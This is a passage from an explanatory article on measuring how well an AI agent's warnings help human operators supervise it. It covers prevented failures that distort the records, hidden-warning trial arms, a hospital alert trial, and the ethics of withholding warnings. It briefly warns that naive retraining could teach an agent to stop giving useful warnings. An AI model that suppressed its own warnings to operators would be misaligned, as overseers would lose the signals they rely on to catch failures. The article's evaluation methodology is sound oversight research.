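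Few of these participants resembled professional operators. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, and many tasks had little to do with their expertise. Someone who supervises the same agent every day has more at stake, and has more time both to learn which warnings to believe and to grow tired of them.

### Failures that the warning prevented

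When an operator acts on a correct warning and prevents the failure, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Suppose an operator intervenes at all 150 warnings and never otherwise. Suppose also that this fixes 40 of the 60 warned runs that would have failed, and spoils no others. The records then show only 20 failures among the 150 warnings, so the positive predictive value appears to be 13% instead of 40%. With the 40 failures that had no warning, the apparent sensitivity is 20 / (20 + 40) = 33% instead of 60%.

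If the operator responded even better and fixed 53 of the 60, warned runs would fail 4.7% of the time (7 in 150), the same as runs without a warning, and the warning would look worthless. A manager might then switch it off, and the failures would return. A developer who used these records to improve the warning could do similar damage by training the agent not to give the warnings that had led the operator to prevent failures.

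A hidden-warning arm corrects the figures. If the software hides half of the 150 warnings, the operator does nothing in those 75 runs and 30 of them fail, so the true failure rate after a warning is 40%. Only 10 of the 75 runs with a visible warning fail, so the visible warnings prevented 20 failures. To estimate sensitivity, the tester doubles the 30 failures to represent all 150 warned runs, then divides the result by the total number of failures, including the 40 without a warning, which gives 60 / (60 + 40) = 60%.

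This correction is complete only if operators don't intervene in the runs with hidden warnings. In the earlier trial, they intervened in 30 of those 75 runs, and some of those interventions will have prevented failures. The comparison between the arms still measures what showing the warning adds to ordinary supervision. But to find out how accurate the warning is, the tester has to let copies of the runs finish without intervention.

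### A trial of hospital alerts

Hospitals have tested alerts by randomly showing or withholding them and measuring what happened to patients. In a trial published in The BMJ in 2021, F. Perry Wilson and colleagues studied alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in six hospitals in the United States. Software detected the condition in 6,030 patients and randomly selected about half of them for alerts. When a clinician opened one of these patients' records, an alert appeared with a set of suggested orders. For the rest, the software recorded the condition but showed no alert.

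The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. This happened to 21.3% of patients with an alert and 20.9% of those without one. The alerts made some recommended care practices more common, so they changed decisions, but patients overall were no better off. If the study had measured only the clinicians' behavior, the alerts would have looked successful.

In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one. These hospitals had only 13% of the patients, and differences in small subgroups are often due to chance. The result is therefore not firm evidence that the alerts caused deaths, but it is a reason not to assume that extra warnings are harmless.

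The trial assigned patients rather than clinicians to groups, so the same doctor could treat patients in both. A doctor who learned something from one alert could apply it to a patient whose alert was hidden, which would make the two groups more alike. The same problem arises when an operator carries a lesson from one run to the next.

### When hiding a warning is unethical

Hiding a warning is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether showing it helps and a failure would do little harm, such as a wrong answer to a practice question. Hiding is not acceptable when good evidence already shows that the warning prevents serious harm, or when the failure could injure someone or destroy something that can't be restored. Operators should not be blamed for failures whose warnings the tester withheld. They should know that the trial will hide some warnings, even if they don't know which, and other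 people whom a failure could harm should have a say.

The tester can also delay the warning instead of hiding it permanently. In the database example, step 29 is the last chance to save the phone numbers. If the operator needs five steps to react, the software can hold back a warning from step 20 until step 24 and still leave enough time. The tester then learns how often operators notice the problem on their own in those four steps. That figure underestimates how often they would have noticed it by step 29, but the delay adds little risk to the phone numbers. The software should also show the warning immediately if the agent tries to delete anything during the delay.

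Replaying recorded runs removes the risk. Operators watch old runs in a test environment, some with the warnings and some without, and decide when to step in. After each decision, the tester can let the saved run continue to see whether the decision helped. Operators may be more alert in an exercise than in normal work, though, so a replay can overstate how much they would notice without the warnings.

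If every team will eventually receive the warnings, the tester can randomize the order in which teams get them and compare those that have them with those still waiting. Making some teams wait is easier to defend when the developer could not have supplied them all at once. The analysis must account for other changes during the same months, such as a new version of the agent.

When every operator must see every warning from the start, the tester can still compare runs just above and just below the warning threshold. If the display gives a warning at a stated risk of 60% or more, runs with a risk of 59% and 61% should be much alike except for the warning. A jump in interventions at 60% is good evidence that the warning changed decisions, provided that operators can't see the underlying number. The result applies only to runs near the threshold, and the comparison needs many of them. There may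 be too few, because the risks models state are often round numbers.
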